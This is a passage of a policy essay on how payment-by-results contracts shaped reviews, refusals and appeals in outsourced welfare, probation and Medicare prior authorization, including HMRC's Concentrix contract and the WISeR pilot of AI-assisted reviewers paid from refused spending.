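Koning and Heinrich's study also starts from contracts that already paid half by results, so it could measure only the move from half to full results pay. In the Chinese factory experiment, the damage to quality came almost entirely from workers who had been on a flat wage. If contractors behave similarly, moving from no results pay to half may do more harm than moving from half to full.

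### Probation by telephone

In 2014 the Ministry of Justice replaced 35 probation trusts in England and Wales with a public service for high-risk offenders and 21 private companies for everyone else. The Independent put the companies' share of the work at about 70 per cent. Payment by results had little to do with the best-known failure of this reform, called Transforming Rehabilitation, although it is a standard example of such payment going wrong.

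Some probation companies supervised certain offenders only by telephone, calling them every six weeks or so and never meeting them face to face, according to HM Inspectorate of Probation's *Probation reforms falter, disclosing deep seated problems, says Chief Inspector* (2017). The chief inspector, Glenys Stacey, called it "inexplicable" that anyone had allowed this in the name of innovation. In *Overstretched private probation companies struggling with poor enforcement of community sentences*, the inspectorate linked too little contact to poor decisions about people who broke the terms of their sentences. An officer who hardly knows an offender has little basis for judging whether a missed appointment matters.

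Most of the companies' income was a fee for carrying out sentences, based on the number of people they supervised and the type of sentence. A smaller part depended on reoffending. The fee was the same for a meeting as for a phone call, so companies saved money by dropping meetings. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny's model predicts that a firm paid a fixed price will make such savings.

Falling volumes made the temptation much stronger. Suppose a company has fixed costs of £6 million, earns £1,000 per offender and spends £300 per offender on contact. With 10,000 offenders it makes a profit of £1 million. With 7,500 it loses £750,000 and has to cut its contact spending by a third to break even. The companies did receive less work than they had planned for, partly because courts changed their sentencing. Stacey blamed "unexpected changes in sentencing, severe financial stresses and cutbacks, and IT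 failings", according to PoliticsHome's *Probation watchdog chief blasts failure of ‘inexplicable’ Government reforms*.

If meetings prevent crime, the payment for lower reoffending should, if anything, have encouraged more of them. But the payment was small and came late. Officials had to wait a year to see whether people reoffended, and then longer for the courts to convict them, so the first results came only in late 2017. By then some companies had been supervising people by telephone for a while.

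Services other than supervision were also weak. The Howard League (2016), a penal reform charity, reported that inspectors found in 2016 that more than two-thirds of people leaving prison had not had enough help beforehand with housing, work or money. The inspectorate's *Post-release supervision for short-term prisoners* found no tangible reduction in reoffending among people who had served short sentences. Inspectors can judge the quality of supervision well, but they had no similar group of offenders under a different contract for comparison.

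The National Audit Office concluded that the ministry had "set itself up to fail", according to Civil Service World. HM Inspectorate of Probation's *2021 Annual Report* (2022) records that the companies' work returned to a single public service on 26 June 2021. For a purchaser of AI-assisted decisions, probation is mainly a warning about fees that stay the same however carefully the contractor works. If the contractor is losing money now, a small bonus for good outcomes two years later will not stop it from cutting reviewers' time.

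### When investors carry the risk

The investors in a social impact bond pay a separate provider, usually a charity, to run the service. If an independent evaluator finds that the result has reached a set threshold, the purchaser repays the investors with a return. The provider often receives an ordinary fee and may lose nothing if the service fails. Any pressure on the provider for results comes from the investors, who can ask for data, change the service or replace its managers.

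The world's first social impact bond began at Peterborough prison in 2010. Investors put up about £5 million for a service that supported men leaving the prison after sentences of less than a year. Independent assessors counted the men's reconvictions in the year after release and compared them with those of similar men leaving other prisons. Investors would recover their money if reconvictions fell by at least 7.5 per cent across all the groups of men in the scheme. They fell by 9 per cent, and the investors earned about 3 per cent a year.

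The contract gave the charities little reason to cream or park, because the assessors counted every eligible man who left the prison, including those who refused help. They also counted every reconviction, not just whether a man had any. Suppose 1,000 men would normally have 1,500 reconvictions, and the 100 most prolific account for 600 of them. Preventing a quarter of those 600 cuts the total by 10 per cent. A service that focused on 300 men with 150 reconvictions between them would have to prevent all 150 to achieve the same reduction.

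Peterborough is good evidence that a contract can give providers a reason to help the hardest cases. Because the men in the comparison group had no equivalent service, the results can't show whether the bond worked better than a grant would have. The ministry cut the scheme short when Transforming Rehabilitation extended supervision to prisoners on short sentences.

At New York's Rikers Island jail, a bond that began in 2012 paid for therapy to improve teenagers' decision-making. Goldman Sachs lent the money, and Bloomberg Philanthropies guaranteed most of it. The Vera Institute of Justice, a research organisation, measured how many days the teenagers later spent back in jail and compared them with teenagers of the same ages from earlier years. It used the record of slightly older inmates to adjust for other changes over time. It found no significant reduction, so the programme ended in 2015.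 Goldman Sachs lost about $1.2 million and the charity covered another $6 million. Under the contract, the city paid nothing for the failed result, because an evaluator with no stake in the result had measured the outcome against a comparison group.

Utah's preschool bond, which started in 2013, had no such comparison. Its investors, who included Goldman Sachs, earned money for each child who avoided special education after attending preschool. The scheme used a picture vocabulary test to decide which children would otherwise have needed special education. In the first year, 110 four-year-olds scored low enough to count, and only one of them used special education in kindergarten. Investors received about $267,000 for the other 109.

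This would be an extraordinary success if nearly all 110 children had been heading for special education. But a low score on an English vocabulary test may just mean that a child speaks another language at home. If 30 of the children would have needed special education without preschool, the scheme prevented 29 placements and paid for 109.

The Utah measure is also closer to a share of savings than it looks. Children with disabilities are entitled to special education, and the bond counted a child who did not receive it as a success. A child who needed help and went without would have earned the investors the same payment as one who no longer needed it. A contract meant to reward better outcomes can therefore end up rewarding the absence of a service. Schools, not investors, decided who received special education, and the payment terms are not evidence that any school wrongly refused a child.

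Few social impact bonds can be compared with another way of paying for the same work, but one in Kirklees, in the north of England, can. The council there used to pay several organisations fixed fees to help vulnerable people keep their homes. In 2019 it moved this work to a social impact bond with support from the Life Chances Fund, a UK government fund that topped up payments for results. Many of the same organisations kept providing the help, so University of Oxford researchers could compare the two arrangements.

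Keeping the same organisations removes the common difficulty that good charities may be the ones that seek out bonds. But the bond also brought in a new central team to manage the providers and track their results. If the service improved, the council might have achieved the same improvement by hiring that team without changing the fees. To separate the effect of the new management from that of the new fees, the council would have needed to give some providers the new management on their old fixed fees.

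### The families who had "turned around"

England's Troubled Families programme shows how much the success rate reported under payment by results can differ from a programme's real effect. From 2012 the government offered councils up to £4,000 for each family they helped with problems such as truancy, crime and unemployment. It paid part of the money at the start and the rest when the council reported that the family had met set criteria, such as having its children back in school. Councils checked their own claims, and officials made spot checks. By 2015 councils had reported success with 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 99 per cent.

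Independent researchers then compared families in the programme with similar families outside it, using official records. Their evaluation, published in 2016, found no consistent sign that the programme had affected school attendance, offending, employment or time on benefits. Both findings can be true, because families tend to join such a programme when their problems are at their worst. Many would have improved anyway, and a council could claim payment for each one that did.

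A later phase, which also paid councils partly by results, did better. Evaluators found that 1.7 per cent of children in the programme were in care about two years after joining, compared with 2.5 per cent of similar children outside it. This contrast suggests that the form of payment did not by itself determine whether the programme worked. It did affect what the government knew about the first phase, because nearly all the reported results came from people who gained by reporting them.

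### How much weight each result can bear

| Scheme | What was measured | Who verified it | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work Programme fees | Months in work | Officials, using tax records and sample checks | None |
| Work Programme, Kay and Marlow's study | Days in work and on benefit | Government analysts | People who qualified just after it closed |
| Dutch job contracts | Jobs found and length of job contract | Researchers, using the benefit administration's records | Types of client still on partial results pay |
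| Probation supervision | Contact with offenders and quality of help | Independent inspectors | None |
| Peterborough | Reconvictions | Independent assessors | Similar men leaving other prisons |
| Rikers Island | Days back in jail | Independent evaluator | Teenagers from earlier years |
| Utah preschool | Use of special education | School records | None |
| Troubled Families success rate | Families meeting set criteria | Councils, with official spot checks | None |
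| Troubled Families impact study | Schooling, crime, work and benefits | Independent researchers | Similar families outside the programme |

The two most favorable figures, from Utah and the first phase of Troubled Families, had no comparison group. Of the studies that had one, only the Dutch study compared two forms of payment. It found more gaming and little benefit for the clients who were riskier for the contractor, and a modest benefit with no visible gaming for the others. This supports both the critics' account of why contractors neglect people and the defenders' claim that the harm depends on the contract's details.

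### What carries over to reviews and appeals

A claims contractor could draw up its own red, amber and green list and leave the slow claims waiting. Paying more for complicated claims would help only if the purchaser could identify them more accurately than the Work Programme's benefit categories identified people who needed help. An AI system might make that possible, but a contractor could use the same ability to find the claims it would profit from neglecting.

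Job schemes are a poor guide in other respects. Their contractors are paid when jobseekers get what they want, so the main danger is neglect, whereas a contractor paid a share of savings also gains from refusing people. A parked jobseeker normally keeps their benefit, unlike someone whose claim is wrongly refused. None of these schemes paid contractors for refusing anyone or measured how well contractors handled appeals, so their results can't be used to estimate how many wrongful refusals a commission would cause.

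A purchaser could test whether pay leads contractors to neglect reviews by copying the gradual Dutch change but choosing the order by lottery. It would start with claims offices on a fixed fee and move a random half of them to a fee per case. Independent reviewers would re-examine a sample of cases, as in the trial that HMRC could run, and check how long difficult claims had waited, whether refusal letters gave usable reasons, and whether staff had sent appeal files on time. A second trial could use the same design to test paying contractors a share of savings.

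Such a trial needs many offices, because cases from the same office share managers and habits and so provide less information than unrelated cases. If the correlation between cases in the same office is a modest 0.02, detecting the difference in the HMRC example, 5 against 8 per cent, would take about 64 offices with 100 cases from each. The Work Programme had only 40 contracts, but its roughly 700 subcontractors would have been enough for a trial of this size.

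## What happened to reviews and appeals when welfare decisions were outsourced

Supporters of payment by results expect appeals to expose a contractor's mistakes and clawback to recover the fees it earned from them. HMRC relied on both when it hired the US-owned firm Concentrix to look for errors in tax credits, a benefit for about 4.4 million low-income families. Concentrix earned a percentage of the money it saved, and was supposed to earn nothing on decisions that were overturned. Between 2014 and 2016 it stopped or changed 108,000 awards, and claimants had about a third of those decisions reversed. When the contract ended, HMRC agreed not to take back £6.9 million linked to the reversed decisions.

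### How Concentrix checked a claim

According to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017), HMRC began each check by searching its records for awards that looked wrong. It passed these to Concentrix, which compared them with outside sources such as credit records. A joint bank account might mean that a claimant had an undeclared partner, and unusually high childcare costs were another warning sign. In the 2016 renewal round, Concentrix received about 1.6 million cases, sent 1.2 million back as not worth pursuing, and wrote to 324,000 people asking for proof.

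Claimants had 30 days to answer the letters. HMRC admitted that people had found the early letters too threatening, and the letters were rewritten. The letters carried the logos of both HMRC and Concentrix, and HMRC worried that people would take them for a scam.

From August to April, the tax authority had to show that an award was wrong, but during the annual renewal, from April to August, claimants had to show that their awards were right. A woman whom the data had wrongly linked to a stranger therefore had to prove that she did not live with him, and if she never saw the letter, the firm could stop her payments without hearing from her. Tax Adviser reported that the House of Commons Work and Pensions Committee called this attitude "cut first, think later".

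A claimant who disagreed had 30 days to ask for a mandatory reconsideration, an internal review required before an appeal, and then another 30 days to send new evidence. Until 2013, people could take a disputed Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) decision straight to an independent tribunal, according to Child Poverty Action Group's *'Mandatory Reconsideration' in 2024* (2024). The government extended mandatory reconsideration to tax credits in April 2014 and signed the Concentrix contract a month later. Under the contract, Concentrix reconsidered its own decisions and HMRC handled any later appeals.

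### The price of changing a decision

Concentrix's basic commission was 3.9 per cent of savings. Under the contract, the expected average saving from cases involving an undeclared partner was at least £7,350 during renewals. A case of that size earned the firm £287, and would have earned it £809 after HMRC raised the rate to 11 per cent in October 2015. The firm lost that fee if its own reviewer sided with the claimant. The Social Security Advisory Committee, which advises the government on benefits, warned in July 2016 that this gave staff a reason not to overturn decisions.

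HMRC saw a risk that Concentrix might put profit ahead of service, so it tied the firm's commission to the quality of its decisions. HMRC staff checked a random sample of decisions each month and cut the commission in proportion to the failures, so 90 per cent accuracy earned 90 per cent of the commission. The target was 97 per cent, which Concentrix met only in September 2015.

These checks measured whether the firm had followed HMRC's procedures on the evidence it had, so a decision could pass even if it stopped the award of an entitled parent who had missed the letter. HMRC deducted £2.8 million for poor quality from a contract that paid £23.1 million in commission, which suggests that roughly nine in ten sampled decisions passed. Yet 32 per cent of the decisions that went against claimants were later overturned on reconsideration. The sample may also have included decisions to leave an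 award unchanged, which claimants had no reason to dispute.

The original contract also set minimum "strike rates". Concentrix had to find error or fraud in at least 25 per cent of the undeclared-partner cases it investigated at renewal, and in 27 per cent of the childcare cases. It could meet these targets by choosing cases more carefully or by judging them more harshly. The Independent reported that the chair of the Work and Pensions Committee blamed the strike rate for driving families to food banks. However, HMRC had dropped the strike rate as a performance target by the time of the 2016 crisis, though the higher commission still rewarded finding errors.

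### Higher pay, then a backlog

By May 2015 Concentrix was telling HMRC that the contract was unprofitable. Savings and commission were both far below forecast. Between November 2014 and September 2015 the company met only 104 of 242 monthly performance indicators, and in July 2015 it answered 4.8 per cent of calls within five minutes, against a target of 90 per cent.

HMRC responded by nearly tripling the basic commission. In return, the firm provided more detailed plans and accepted new deductions, capped at 10 per cent of commission, for missing targets on phone calls and post. One MP asked why HMRC would pay more for failure. Nick Lodge, a senior HMRC official, replied that the contract was not working financially for the firm and that service had improved for some months after the change, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2017).

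Performance worsened again in the next renewal season. Concentrix planned to close 30,000 cases a week in July 2016, but between May and July it averaged 6,200. By the end of August, it had failed to deal with claimants' evidence within 30 days in more than 129,000 cases. People rang to ask what had happened. In one August week the firm received 48,000 calls, six times its forecast, and left 19,000 unanswered. A computer fault also locked staff out of claimants' records for 26 hours.

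Meanwhile, HMRC's own system had stopped payments to about 45,500 people in Concentrix's caseload who had not renewed in time, more than twice the number the firm had planned for. The year before, HMRC had spread such terminations over six weeks at Concentrix's request. In 2016 it made them in about a week. Philip Cassidy, a senior executive at the firm, told MPs that spreading them out again would have avoided the crisis. Lodge thought it would have made only a marginal difference, and said the firm had not asked for it that year.

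On 20 September 2016, when the renewal work should have finished, 181,000 cases were still open. HMRC took them back and agreed with Concentrix in November to end the contract early. Concentrix estimated that people whose payments it had wrongly stopped went without money for six to eight weeks, but HMRC kept no record of how long they waited.

### Who paid for the mistakes

In a parliamentary answer recorded by Parallel Parliament, a minister said that HMRC made additional payments only for correct changes to claims. The exit settlement departed from that rule because HMRC agreed not to adjust £6.9 million, or about £197 for each of the 35,000 decisions overturned on reconsideration. By mid-December 2016, HMRC had paid claimants £86,815 in compensation for complaints about Concentrix, or about £2.50 per overturned decision.

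HMRC had reason to settle, since it expected high costs if it simply cancelled the contract and a long court case if it accused the firm of breaching it. But the clawback therefore failed when the firm had most to repay. A purchaser that needs a failing contractor's cooperation to hand over thousands of open cases is in a poor position to demand refunds.

The public also lost money because HMRC moved its own staff from other fraud and error work to redo the firm's cases. *Concentrix fiasco cost HMRC at least £38m, papers reveal* (Dunton, 2017) reports that HMRC gave up an estimated £38 million in savings this way. HMRC had deducted £3.5 million from its payments to the firm for poor quality and service.

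### How far commission was to blame

Jon Thompson, then HMRC's chief executive, told MPs that the contract gave Concentrix's staff an incentive to do things they might not otherwise do, though he did not question the firm's integrity. He said he would not use full payment by results for this work again. HMRC later accepted that the method was "wholly wrong" for this type of service, according to Revenuebenefits' *Public Accounts Committee report Concentrix*. The admissions are important, but HMRC made them after a public scandal, when blaming the form of contract was easier than defending its own management.

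The backlog is hard to explain by eagerness to make savings, because it cost Concentrix money. The firm earned about £30 in commission for each case it completed. At that rate, the 181,000 unfinished cases would have brought in about £5.5 million, but it received £0.8 million for the work it had done on them. It reported a loss of £20.5 million on the whole contract. If Concentrix had cared only about commission and had enough trained staff, it would have opened the post and completed these cases.

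The National Audit Office attributed the collapse to slow casework, too few people on the phones and computer faults. The auditors counted a peak of 146 full-time staff in the call centre, against 189 in the plan. Cassidy objected that this included only time spent talking to claimants, and said the firm had 579 staff in August when it had promised 509. HMRC had meanwhile cut its own contract team from 120 people to 42, partly because some had finished helping the firm set up.

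HMRC had seen similar faults in a 2013 trial, when it paid another company, Transactis, a fixed fee rather than commission to check tax credit claims. Transactis reached the right result under HMRC's procedures only 70 per cent of the time, and the firm that ran its phone line answered 68 per cent of calls. HMRC then launched a much larger scheme using a payment method that the trial had not tested.

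Payment by results still contributed to the staff shortage, because it tied the contractor's income to the savings it made. HMRC chose it partly to move the financial risk to the contractor. When savings were lower than HMRC had forecast, Concentrix's income fell, but it still had letters to send and calls to answer. The same thing happened in the Work Programme, where contractors cut spending on people with health problems after fewer of them than expected found jobs. A fee per case would have given Concentrix a steadier income, but also a reason to rush cases.

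HMRC also pressed for savings. After Concentrix narrowed its 1.5 million records to 324,000, HMRC emailed that it would expect a higher return from such a caseload if its own staff were doing the work. The firm's decision to drop more than a million cases is some evidence that it didn't go after everyone it could, but a contractor on commission also has good reason to drop cases that are unlikely to earn it money.

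The reconsideration results are the best evidence on whether the fee biased the firm's reviews. Claimants won about seven in ten of the reconsiderations from 2015. Concentrix presumably decided most of these, so it reversed many of its own decisions even though each reversal cost it a fee. Claimants won nearly nine in ten of those from 2016. HMRC staff began taking over the reconsiderations that September, and Thompson told MPs that just over 90 per cent of the challenges from that summer's renewals were going the claimant's way, according to UK Parliament. HMRC's staff may have been more generous than the firm's, or the backlog may have produced more obvious mistakes. HMRC could have tested this by having both groups decide the same sample of cases.

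### The people who did not challenge

The share of people who challenged a decision changed dramatically in a year.

| | 2015 renewals | 2016 renewals |
|---|---|---|
| People Concentrix wrote to | 259,116 | 324,351 |
| Awards it stopped or changed | 38,858 | 59,059 |
| Requests for reconsideration | 7,710 | 34,759 |
| Requests as a share of awards stopped or changed | 20% | 59% |

The rules were the same in both years, but in August 2016 MPs and the press took up the complaints about Concentrix. People who might have assumed that their decision was final learned that thousands of others were fighting theirs. More of the 2016 decisions may also have been wrong. Either way, the firm's exposure to clawback depended on how many people challenged its decisions as well as on the quality of its work.

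Taxation's *HMRC agrees changes to checking process* (2017) reports that MPs feared the procedure had put off people whose challenges would have succeeded. Purchasers seldom review unchallenged decisions, but HMRC reviewed 31,175 of them at the MPs' request. It was worried enough about 5,000 of these, or 16 per cent, to ask the claimant for more information, according to Taxation's *HMRC goes extra mile* (2017).

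The queries allow only a rough estimate, because a query does not prove an error. If 16 per cent of unchallenged decisions were wrong in both years, there would have been about 5,000 unchallenged wrongful refusals in 2015, compared with 5,500 that people challenged and won. Only about half of the people wrongly refused that year would then have challenged the decision, compared with close to nine in ten in 2016. Even if HMRC had enforced every refund, Concentrix would have kept its commission on nearly half of its wrongful refusals from 2015.

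The true number of errors could be higher. HMRC's reviewers started from the file, and the file of someone who never replied might contain nothing to suggest they were entitled. The review may also have been incomplete. According to Treasury minutes, the review and the reconsiderations together covered every award that Concentrix had stopped or changed, but they total about 73,000 cases and the National Audit Office counted 108,000.

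Very few claimants reached an independent appeal. About 7,000 people lost at reconsideration, and HMRC received 795 appeals, equivalent to less than 1 per cent of the number of decisions that went against claimants. Claimants won 482 of the 601 appeals that had finished by December 2016, in some cases because HMRC conceded after reviewing the decision. Although most completed appeals succeeded, there were too few to have had much effect on the firm's income.

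Concentrix's claimants were not unusual in this. Fewer than 1 per cent of social security claimants appeal, according to the Social Security Advisory Committee's *Decision Making and Mandatory Reconsideration*. Some don't know what they are entitled to and assume that the department must be right. Others are ill, doubt that anyone will change the decision, or are frightened of facing a judge. A short first sanction may cost someone too little to seem worth challenging. Appeals fell sharply after the government made reconsideration compulsory. There may be several reasons for the fall, but the committee heard concerns that people with strong cases were giving up.

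The law reform charity JUSTICE reached a similar view in *Reforming Benefits Decision-Making* (2021). It wanted people to be able to appeal straight to the tribunal, and for each appeal to automatically make the DWP look at the decision again. The department could still correct mistakes early, but claimants would have to act only once. For a contractor that has to refund its fees, this change would increase the share of wrongful refusals that cost it money.

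### Disability assessments and the reversal rate

Private firms also assess people who claim British disability and sickness benefits. A health professional employed by the firm examines the claimant and writes a report, and a DWP official then decides. The firms have been paid largely per assessment, whether or not the claimant gets the benefit. If commission were the main cause of wrongful refusals, one might expect these decisions to be overturned less often on appeal than decisions about tax credits.

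In each quarter of 2015–16, tribunals changed between 57 and 63 per cent of the decisions they heard on Personal Independence Payment, which helps with the extra costs of disability. The figure was 58 per cent in every quarter for Employment and Support Allowance, and between 44 and 52 per cent for tax credits, including cases with no link to Concentrix. In 2023, MPs were still asking the government to reduce a high rate of reversals, according to Social Care Today's *Benefits health assessments system continues to let people down, says MPs* (2023).

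So a high reversal rate can arise even when contractors are not paid to refuse people. This does not show that fees per assessment do more harm than commission, because deciding how far someone can walk without pain takes more judgement than checking a childcare bill.

In a trial between July and October 2012, the DWP asked judges to record one main reason each time they overturned a benefit decision. They did so for 64 per cent of about 28,000 cases.

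| Main reason for overturning the decision | Share of cases with a reason |
|---|---|
| Convincing spoken evidence from the hearing | 63% |
| A different conclusion from much the same facts | 23% |
| New documents | 13% |
| A misapplied law or a significant error in a medical report | 1% |

On these figures, judges seldom blamed the medical report. But a hurried assessor could write a report with no visible errors and still fail to ask the question that brought out the decisive answer at the hearing. The claimant might equally have explained themselves better at the hearing, to a panel with more time and expertise. The MPs' proposal in 2023 to record assessments by default would help distinguish these explanations, because a reviewer could hear what the claimant originally told the assessor. It would also make clawback fairer, since the purchaser could charge the firm for evidence it ignored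 without penalising it for evidence it never had a chance to hear.

A careful firm and a careless one can have the same reversal rate even if the tribunal decides every case correctly. Suppose two firms each refuse 1,000 people. The first wrongly refuses 100, and 30 of those people appeal, along with 20 whom it was right to refuse. The second wrongly refuses 400, but its letters are so confusing that only 12 of those people appeal, along with 8 whom it was right to refuse. Both firms have a reversal rate of 60 per cent, although the second made four times as many mistakes. A purchaser that took back the fee for each refusal overturned on appeal would take 30 fees from the careful firm and 12 from the careless one.

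A random sample of refusals would expose the difference, but the DWP's regular checks covered only people who were receiving a benefit. Its staff reviewed more than 23,000 claims in 2014–15 to estimate fraud and error, and the sample left out anyone the department had wrongly turned away altogether. The advisory committee recommended that the department find a way to include them.

### Sanctions in Florida

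Contractors in Florida's welfare-to-work programme had a different reason to be strict. The state regularly ranked its regions on results such as how many people were working, and a contractor with poor results could lose money or its contract. A parent who missed a required activity, such as a job-search class, could lose the whole family's cash aid. Case managers, many of them employed by contractors, requested these sanctions and a state agency imposed them.

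The political scientists Joe Soss, Richard Fording and Sanford Schram studied the programme in the 2000s, using interviews and official records. They found that local offices tended to sanction more people after receiving poor performance results. One possible reason is that the threat of losing money makes other clients attend. Another is that sanctions can raise the participation rate by removing people who aren't taking part from the count. If 40 out of 100 people are taking part in required activities, the rate is 40 per cent. If the office sanctions 20 of the others and they drop out of the count, the rate rises to 50 per cent, although nobody new has taken part.

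This is stronger evidence than the Concentrix case that pressure for results can change how staff treat people, because the researchers could follow many offices as their results rose and fell. It does not show how many of the sanctions were wrong. Clawback would have had little effect, because the contractors earned no separate fee per sanction for the state to take back when a parent won an appeal. To penalize contractors for wrongful sanctions, the state would have had to count those sanctions against them in the rankings.

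## Medicare's AI reviewers, paid from the spending they refuse

The Medicare pilot WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) is the most direct test so far of whether paying commission on refusals weakens safeguards when an AI system helps make the decisions. Since January 2026, technology companies have reviewed requests for 13 types of treatment in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company in each state. A company that refuses a request can earn up to a quarter of what Medicare would typically have spent. CMS plans to run the pilot until the end of 2031.

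The treatments include steroid injections for back pain, implanted nerve stimulators and, in some states, skin substitutes for wounds that do not heal. CMS chose treatments it considered prone to fraud and waste. It had good reason to examine skin substitutes, because Medicare's spending on them rose from about $510 million in 2019 to $10.3 billion in 2024, according to KFF. Most of that growth came from higher prices, which prior authorization does not change, and CMS cut the price separately in 2026. Most patients who need approval under WISeR want one of the other treatments, usually for pain.

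### From request to appeal

Doctors can request approval before treating a patient, either from the company directly or through the regional contractor that processes Medicare claims. Under CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), the company uses software and clinicians to compare the patient's records with Medicare's existing coverage rules. A clinician must review every refusal, but not every approval. CMS expects an answer within three days, or two if a delay could endanger the patient. An approval lasts 120 days.

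If the company refuses, the doctor can resubmit the request any number of times and ask to discuss it with one of the company's clinicians. A formal appeal is harder to reach because only a denied claim can be appealed. The doctor has to treat the patient, submit a claim that the regional contractor will deny, and then appeal the denial. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, the doctor must also give the patient a notice of non-coverage before the treatment. Someone therefore has to risk the cost of the treatment before an appeal can begin.

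A doctor can also treat the patient without requesting approval first. The regional contractor then holds the claim while the company requests the medical records, which the doctor has 45 days to supply. The company decides whether Medicare pays, and earns its percentage if it refuses the claim.

### What a refusal earns

When a company refuses a request for prior authorization, its fee is:

Fee = benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

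The benchmark is Medicare's recent average spending in that area on a visit that included the treatment, excluding the patient's share. The discount is the share of claims for the treatment that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in that state in 2025, since CMS does not want to pay for savings it was already making. The discount is probably small, because the regional contractors reviewed few claims before WISeR. The 25 per cent rate is the same for every treatment and state.

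The quality multiplier is 100 per cent for a company that earns at least 85 per cent of the available quality points, 95 per cent for a score from 60 to 84, and 90 per cent for anything lower. KFF put the average cost of a visit for a stimulator at $17,200 in 2024. The table uses that figure and two invented ones, a cost of $500 for an injection and a discount of 5 per cent.

| | Stimulator | Injection |
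|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | $17,200 | $500 |
| After the discount | $16,340 | $475 |
| Fee with a quality score of 85 or more | $4,085 | $119 |
| Fee with a score from 60 to 84 | $3,881 | $113 |
| Fee with a score below 60 | $3,677 | $107 |

Half an hour of a doctor's time costs little compared with the $4,085 a company earns by refusing a stimulator request, so the company has a strong incentive to examine the request closely, mainly for grounds to refuse it. For an injection, the same half-hour could cost more than the fee. The company earns nothing for approving either request, so it saves money by letting software handle approvals. Humata Health reviews requests in Oklahoma, and its chief executive, Jeremy Friese, said its system gives an "immediate yes" in 88 per cent of cases where the clinical data support approval, according to KFF Health News' *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients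 and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (2026). Quick approvals benefit both patients and the company.

Medicare's interests and the company's diverge after a refusal. The company loses its fee if it approves a resubmission that the doctor sends within 120 days, or if a later appeal succeeds. But the payment rules do not make the fee depend on anyone submitting a claim, so the company apparently earns as much when a patient gives up as when the refusal was correct. The company can also refuse a request because of technical errors, and the rules do not exclude those refusals from payment if the request contains the basic details needed to calculate a fee.

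The formula also leaves out what happens to the patient next. One New Jersey doctor told KFF Health News that a patient waiting for approval of a back procedure had gone to hospital for more expensive care. If the company had refused that request, the formula would have counted the whole benchmark as a saving.

### What the safeguards cost a company

CMS defends the design by pointing to several safeguards, each of which costs the company time or threatens its income.

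| Safeguard | Effect on the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A clinician reviews every refusal | Pays for the clinician's time | A signature does not show how closely the clinician read the file |
| One payment per patient and treatment | Earns nothing extra for refusing again | A request made after 120 days counts as new for payment |
| Unlimited resubmissions | Bears the cost, and loses the fee if it approves one in time | The doctor has to try again |
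| Recoupment after a successful appeal | Loses the whole fee | Someone has to provide the treatment first |
| Audits and quality scores | Loses up to 10% of its fees | A company can miss 15% of the points and still earn full pay |
| Corrective action plans, withheld pay and termination | Could lose all its income from the pilot | CMS has to decide to act |

The quality adjustment is weak. EFF, a digital-rights group that sued CMS to obtain records of the pilot, pointed out that low scores reduce pay by only 5 to 10 per cent. A company can make up for that by refusing more. Suppose it earns $119 for each of 1,000 refusals. It would need 53 more refusals at the same rate to recover the loss from falling to the middle band, or 112 more if it fell to the bottom band. Below a score of 60, further mistakes do not reduce the multiplier.

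Recoupment takes back the whole fee, but only after a successful appeal, and few refusals are appealed. In 2022, before WISeR, doctors, suppliers and patients appealed only 6.4 per cent of refused prior authorization requests in traditional Medicare, and won 28.7 per cent of those appeals, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). At the same rates under WISeR, CMS would take back the fee on fewer than 2 in every 100 refusals. Resubmissions could cancel many more fees, without anyone having to risk the cost of treatment. How many doctors resubmit depends partly on whether the refusal letter states what was missing. CMS writes or approves the letter templates and requires a detailed explanation.

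CMS has also introduced exemptions to spare reliable doctors the paperwork. From July 2026, doctors no longer need permission if they have made at least 10 requests and had at least 90 per cent of them approved. A company may set a lower threshold but not a higher one.

How this rule affects the company again depends on the price of the treatment. If each review costs $30, reviewing ten injection requests costs $300 and refusing one brings in $119, so the company gains by exempting the doctor. With stimulators, one refusal brings in enough to pay for more than a hundred reviews, so the company would do better to keep the doctor under review, which it could do by refusing two of the ten requests. There is no evidence that any company has done this, but CMS could check by looking for doctors whose approval rates are just below 90 per cent.

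### The first months

*AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies about their performance between January and March 2026. On 6 February, CMS told Genzeon, the New Jersey reviewer, that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some of them already 23 days old. Later that month, it learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients. Innovaccer, in Ohio, had still not opened its online portal by an extended deadline of 5 February, so CMS demanded a corrective action plan and threatened to withhold the company's pay.

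In March CMS wrote to Virtix Health, which reviews requests in Washington, about blank or incomplete letters and "denial patterns that raise questions". According to EFF, Virtix refused more requests than it approved in the first three months, and CMS required it to submit a corrective action plan. Two companies refused a combined total of more than 20,000 requests in that period. That is a lot compared with the 207,500 people who received these treatments in all six states in 2024, although one patient can account for several requests.

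EFF's records, about 1,000 pages released in September 2026, also show that companies missed the three-day limit on a significant number of requests and left one unanswered for 83 days. Cohen and Guariglia (2026), in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare’s AI Experiment*, announced the release of more than 800 further pages in October.

Hospitals in Washington reported some of the longest waits. In April their state association surveyed 16 hospitals and found that approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals used to complete in about two. The University of Washington's medical system had nearly 100 patients waiting for spinal injections. More than 18,600 people in the state used the affected treatments in 2024, according to the office of Senator Cantwell, a Democrat who published the survey. Hospitals benefit from fewer checks on their bills,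 but CMS's own letters support their complaint about delays.

Some doctors also suspected that the AI systems had misread their patients' records. James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, told KFF Health News that the company had refused a procedure because of numbness, although he had recorded four times that the patient had none. An Arizona doctor whose patient needed an injection in the neck received a refusal about the middle of the back. A clinician should have reviewed both refusals. Friese said he had not heard of any cases of AI making up information, and these two accounts do not establish whether software or a person made the mistakes.

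The companies mostly blamed a rushed start. Genzeon took "full responsibility" and said it had dealt with most causes of its backlog. Zyter, which joined about a month after the others, said its problems "were technical in nature and did not affect the clinical review process". Virtix Health's *Advancing Appropriate Care Under the WISeR Model*, a general defence of its work, says the company joined to show that prior authorization could protect patients and support doctors. Abe Sutton, who directs the part of CMS that runs the pilot, told KFF Health News that WISeR "aims to reduce inappropriate care without delaying appropriate care".

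### Refusal rates without a commission

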